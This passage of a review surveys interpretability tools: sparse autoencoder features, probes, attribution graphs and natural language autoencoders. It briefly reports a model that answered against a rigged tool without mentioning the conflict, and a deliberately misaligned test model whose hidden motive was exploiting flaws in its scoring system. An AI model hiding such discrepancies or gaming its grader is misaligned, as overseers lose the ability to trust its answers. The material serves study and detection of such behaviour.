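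These guarantees concern how well a label matches a neuron's activity. They don't show that the network uses the neuron for its prediction, or that the match will hold on other kinds of data. Yan and colleagues mention a neuron that seems to detect cloudy lungs in X-rays but really responds to a hospital's markings. If the clouding and the markings always occurred together in the sample, the wrong label would get a perfect score.

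### Features that split and absorb each other

A larger dictionary adds features and also changes the existing ones. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Such splitting does little harm, since both features are easy to name and a researcher can add them together.

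Combinations of properties are harder to interpret. Leask and colleagues give the example of coloured shapes. A set of six features, for three colours and three shapes, can describe a blue square with two active features, while a set of nine, one for each combination, needs only one active feature. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the set of nine, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

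To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 2,304 features, on the directions of the features in a 49,152-feature dictionary. The second SAE described each direction using about four of its features. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini, given only the labels of the parts, picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time. The other four options were random features, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough. The second SAE also explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so these breakdowns leave out much of it.

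Absorption is more misleading, because the feature becomes inactive on some words that its label still covers. Suppose a network adds one direction to the embedding of every word that starts with S, and another direction of the same length, at right angles to the first, for the word "short". An SAE with a feature for each direction reconstructs "short" with two strengths of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs it equally well with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that includes the "starts with S" direction, and a "starts with S" feature that is inactive on "short".

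In one of the Gemma SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found that feature 6510 looks like a detector of words that start with S, with an F1 score (an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low) of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead. Switching off the "short" feature strongly reduced the network's tendency to name S as the first letter. When the researchers first removed the part of the feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect. The network therefore represents the first letter of "short" in a feature that people would label with the word itself.

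Absorption appeared in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs tested, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Allowing more features to be active only partly fixes the problem. Very sparse SAEs tended to have first-letter features with high precision and low recall, while less sparse ones tended to have features with low precision and high recall. Low recall would be a particular concern for someone monitoring a network for deception, since a "deception" feature could fail to activate on the kinds of deception that have their own features.

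### Different runs find different features

SAE training starts from random weights, so researchers can repeat it with a different random seed and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time making the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

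Two SAEs trained from different seeds on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42 per cent of their roughly 32,000 features. On the much larger Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent. Even when nine SAEs were trained on Pythia, each from a different seed, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty shared more features than those that kept only the k strongest features.

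Features without a close match in the other SAE had lower label scores on average, but some were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label score was 0.865, and its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10. A clear label is therefore poor evidence that a feature is one of the network's basic units.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined how much the missing features matter. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in 75 per cent of the other runs on average. Most features reappeared in nearly every other run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. The figure is higher than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two results are compatible because the network, dictionary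 size and training all differed.

The stable features contributed most to next-word prediction. Blanking out stable features hurt prediction much more than blanking out four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the labels for unstable features and 11 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent of the unstable labels and 32 per cent of the stable ones. GPT-5 correctly identified a feature's group from its label alone 88 per cent of the time.

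Unstable features changed direction from run to run but stayed largely within the same region of the embedding, so they were not just noise. The region may reflect something about the network even if no single direction in it does. ELUDE's unnamed directions had a similar ambiguity. Gerasimov and colleagues also built an SAE mostly from stable features collected over several runs, and it reconstructed the embeddings nearly as well as an ordinary one. A researcher who can do several runs can therefore avoid much of the instability.

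A more troubling result in their review comes from Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on networks with random weights and still obtained plausible automatic labels. These networks have learned nothing, so their features can only reflect regularities in the input text.

### When a simple probe does better

A researcher who already knows what to look for can use a simpler tool, the linear probe. It is a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, fitted to examples that people have labelled. Chanin and colleagues trained one for each letter of the alphabet, and no SAE's best first-letter features matched the probes' average F1 score. The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on examples of this task. But it also shows that the information was present in the embedding and that the SAEs had divided it awkwardly.

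*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested SAE features in conditions that should favour them, such as very few training examples or incorrect labels. The features outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results. They are probably more useful for finding things that nobody has thought to label, since someone has to suspect reward-seeking or flattery before building a probe for it.

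### Grouping features by hand

A single prediction can involve hundreds of active features, which is too many to read even if every label is right. In 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, a method that draws an "attribution graph" for one prompt. It replaces part of the network's calculation with features from a relative of the SAE, then estimates how much each active feature raises or lowers later features and the answer. Researchers remove the weakest connections and group features that seem to mean the same thing into "supernodes".

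One of Anthropic's prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. After the features are grouped, the graph shows features for Dallas activating a group for Texas, which together with a group for capitals leads to "Austin". The researchers tested the Texas group by replacing its activity with that of features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the labels alone, since it confirms that the group as a whole affects the answer as its name suggests.

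*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a later example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, and they influenced the answer more than an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output did. This suggests that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool.

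Grouping features makes such an account readable, but the contributions within a group can partly cancel. If three features labelled "Texas" contribute +4, +3 and −2 to the answer "Austin", the graph shows only +5 for the group. It hides the −2 feature, which perhaps counts against "Austin" because it is active mainly for other Texan cities. Replacing the whole group also doesn't test whether each feature belongs in it. Researchers could test that by switching off features one at a time, or by asking a second person to group them without seeing the first person's graph.

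People group features into supernodes after seeing which features matter, when they may already have an explanation in mind. Because an SAE splits features differently from run to run, someone has to decide how similar two features must be to count as one. A supernode is therefore partly a human-defined feature, even though every feature in it comes from the model.

### Asking a language model to describe an embedding

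Another approach trains a language model to describe embeddings in sentences, without using a dictionary. Early versions learned from questions with known answers. *Activation Oracles* (2025), for example, used about a million examples to train models that answer questions about another model's embeddings. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study in which about half of such free-text answers were too generic to check.

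Correct answers may also provide little information about the network. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave a describer embeddings from text that named a country, for example, and asked which currency that country uses. With Llama 3, the describer answered 64 per cent of such questions correctly on average, and the same model also answered 64 per cent correctly when it received the original text instead of the embeddings. With Ministral, the figures were 61 per cent from the embeddings and 68 per cent from the text.

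The describer could therefore have recovered the text from the embeddings and answered from its own knowledge. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the usual objection to interpreting embeddings in words. Li and colleagues tested the objection further with describers that had learned facts the network under study had not. The describers often answered from their own knowledge, so a factually correct answer could still misdescribe the network.

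Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the need for known answers. Their natural language autoencoder, or NLA, uses two further copies of the language model:

1. A verbalizer receives one embedding h and writes a description z.
2. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the embedding.
3. Training adjusts both to reduce the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the rebuilt embedding.

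The reconstructor used the descriptions to account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the embeddings. But the reconstruction objective does not require a description to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on ordinary summaries of the text, because in early trials without this step, some verbalizers wrote gibberish even as reconstruction improved.

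*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the embedding. For example, a verbalizer might write "Paris" whenever the embedding concerns London. If the reconstructor learned to read "Paris" as London, it would reconstruct these embeddings perfectly even though every description was false.

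In the original work, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction, which is evidence against codes hidden in the choice of words. It doesn't rule out the London code, since "Paris" stays the same in French. Changing a description and observing the model is a better test. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed embeddings from both versions, and added the difference to the model's embedding. The intervention worked only about half the time, with the model ending the line with "mouse" or "house". If the descriptions had used a code that swapped the animals' names, the change would not have produced those endings.

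### Are the descriptions true?

Many individual claims in the descriptions are false. Lek, Xia and colleagues (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. A language model answered questions using only the descriptions, and also checked the descriptions' claims against the original text.

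| Model described | Questions about the text answered correctly (%) | Score for predicting the model's behaviour (%) | Claims the text contradicts or does not support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 82.7 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 83.4 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 84.1 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 65.1 | 76.4 |

One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the sentence was about somebody's real name, but it gave the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell" instead. A reader relying on the description could identify the topic but would get the person wrong.

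The last column covers claims that the text doesn't support, some of which may still be true of the model. For example, a claim that the model was about to write "rabbit" would count as unsupported if the text so far contained no rabbit, even if the claim were correct. The text is enough to check claims about what the model has read, but checking claims about what it is computing requires an experiment such as the mouse edit.

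When Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs of their own, the descriptions contained more useful information as reconstruction improved, but also more unsupported claims and worse writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Neither result supports the hope that better reconstruction would make the descriptions more truthful. Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, which rewards a description for narrowing down the range of possible embeddings rather than predicting a single one. It kept most of the gain in useful information with a smaller increase in unsupported claims.

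Readers can filter out some unreliable claims themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately by whether it is true of the embedding and grounded in it, but this still doesn't establish what the model later does with the information.

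Researchers can test explanations of a model against a known answer by planting a secret in the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Its method describes the difference between such a model's embeddings and the original model's, and these descriptions revealed the word in most cases. In detecting models that harmful training had made broadly misaligned, the method did better than one that used only the models' outputs but worse than the best existing tools.

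### How research teams now regard SAE features

Paulo and Belrose quote the early hope that SAEs could list every feature in a model, which might allow researchers to check that the model "will never lie". They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the embeddings, and that other ways are possible. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

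In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety researchers announced that they were giving research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lower priority, in a post titled *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Anthropic has continued to develop the method. In May 2026, it reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether adjusting the feature will change the model's behaviour. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* called SAEs "a valuable tool" and described a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

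Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that trained researchers still need to interpret the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs carefully. It reports a test in which an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. The investigator succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

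In that test, SAE features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored the model's answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both tools on general text, but the NLA had some advantage because it began as a copy of the misaligned model and so already contained that model's knowledge of the flaws.

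Anthropic's researchers now also use SAE features to check the descriptions an NLA produces. They found strong agreement between the two, but SAE features tend to be broad, while the descriptions often make specific claims. For example, a feature for Korean history can support the claim that a text concerns the Joseon dynasty, but it can't confirm that the text mentions a particular king.
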